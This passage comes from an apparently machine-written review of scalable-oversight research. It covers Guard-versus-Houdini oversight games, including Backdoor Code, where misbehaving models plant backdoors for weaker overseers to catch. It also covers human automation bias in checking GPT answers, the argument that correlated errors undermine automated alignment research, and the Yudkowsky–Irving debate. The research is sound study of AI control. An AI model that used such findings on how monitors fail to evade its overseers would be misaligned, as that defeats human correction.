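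In the fitted curves for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap, because Guards gain more from extra capability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps a single step is best again, because the Houdini's skill grows faster and eventually overtakes the Guard's. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that Guards start with an advantage and gain more than Houdinis from each increase in capability.

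The researchers concede that the calculation treats the steps as independent, which real steps may not be. They also tested each game only as a single step, with Houdinis instructed to misbehave. They never used a model that a Guard had successfully overseen as the next Guard. Winning a game would not be enough to justify that, because finding a backdoor catches one bad program but doesn't make the model that wrote it more trustworthy.

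### People who know the model is usually right

Ratings of this kind measure how often an overseer fails, but not why. Recchia and colleagues studied two likely causes in people: automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave an answer and a probability that it was right. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could change their minds. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments for both answers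 written by a language model.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Participants after it | 71% |
| After it, without arguments for both answers | 69% |
| After it, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants would have done better by always agreeing with the model. Talking to it made them more confident in its answer even when the answer was wrong. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when the answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

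The results give a rough estimate of how well these people verified the model's answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they failed to correct it 62.5% of the time. The overall accuracy implies that they agreed with it about 82% of the time when it was right. Youden's index (J), the difference between these two rates, was therefore about 0.2, which is low, although always agreeing would have given higher accuracy and a J of zero. Keeping only the answers these people accepted would divide the odds of a wrong answer by just 1.3.

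Some of the 72 corrections did not come from good supervision. In 20 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 cases, the participants noticed a contradiction in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several of them, or both. The rest were mostly luck or slips, such as entering the opposite of the intended answer.

People who read the arguments for both sides were less swayed by the model and corrected it more often when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved, but not by a statistically significant amount, and their probability estimates were worse. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

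In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data to find out why. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This is consistent with participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise agreeing with the model. A person and a model working this way do better together than either would alone as long as the person knows things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

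A larger body of evidence shows the same dependence on the gap. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Research that people can't reliably score

The capability gap matters most for work that nobody can check against an answer key. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether language models could help align themselves, which would mean relying on the models' research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that this research would contain systematic errors that people miss, even if the models were not trying to deceive anyone.

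The abstract from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives four reasons why this is likely to be worse than with human researchers. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are the ones they tend to miss. The same selection concentrates tasks in a task filter's blind spot. AI systems also make mistakes that don't look like human ones, and they may offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Finally, copies of one model share parameters and training data, so their errors may be more correlated than different people's.

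Correlation also matters when a developer combines results that look sound individually. If ten studies each have an even chance of missing a fatal flaw in a safety plan, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in two if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current oversight methods solve this problem. Neither debate nor reward modelling in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems has a good way to combine correlated evidence, so both may fail.

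This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies to tasks without an objective score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used tasks with an objective score. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small models. The agents could see their scores on some benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents never learned of, and on it the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

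The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the humans had proposed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The study's researchers say that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. But language models grade some of the benchmarks, so the measurement can still depend on a weak verifier.

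### How much of the evidence concerns harm

None of these experiments measured how often a weaker supervisor accepts harmful training tasks. Bowman et al. and Recchia et al. tested people on questions with known answers. Burns et al. trained models on language tasks, chess puzzles and preferences between chatbot replies. Three of the four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* concern trivia, a party game and role-play. Backdoor Code is the only one in which the overseer looks for something malicious, and its backdoors were often obvious to people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured harmful behaviour, but they judged it with fixed benchmarks rather than an overseer weaker than the agents.

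Results on factual questions probably make supervision look easier than it would be for harmful tasks. Recchia's participants knew the model would sometimes be wrong, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. If only one task in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer has far more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Geoffrey Irving, an inventor of the debate method, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning systems far smarter than people is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

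Yudkowsky had earlier argued that if people can't tell good alignment advice from bad, their ratings can't train an AI to give good advice. He asked for a simple principle that would get around this, rather than a complicated scheme whose mistake would be hard to spot. The experiments with people partly support him, since talking with a model that was wrong about law or medicine still made people more confident in its answer.

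Supporters of scalable oversight reply that, in a method such as debate, the overseer only has to judge small steps that people usually get right. In comments on the theory of debate, Irving says this requires the stability condition in the prover-estimator proof and a first debater that knows how to answer the claims correctly. These conditions concern the question and the debater more than the judge, so the disagreement is about whether they can hold for the questions that matter for aligning very capable systems.

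Some early supporters of debate expected that it could align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and that below the threshold it would achieve nothing or end in disaster. They called this mostly an educated guess. The curve that Engels and colleagues use allows for such a threshold, since it is flat until a Guard is capable enough to play the game, but it can't show whether people are above the threshold for questions about harm.

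Irving also thinks that experiments on scalable oversight since the original debate paper have lacked the statistical power to detect the obfuscated arguments that Barnes described. He hopes for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke the problem. The debate game in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* used 80 questions, 20 from each of four datasets. Even if none of them had produced an obfuscated argument, the rule of three would only show that fewer than about 4% of similar questions do.
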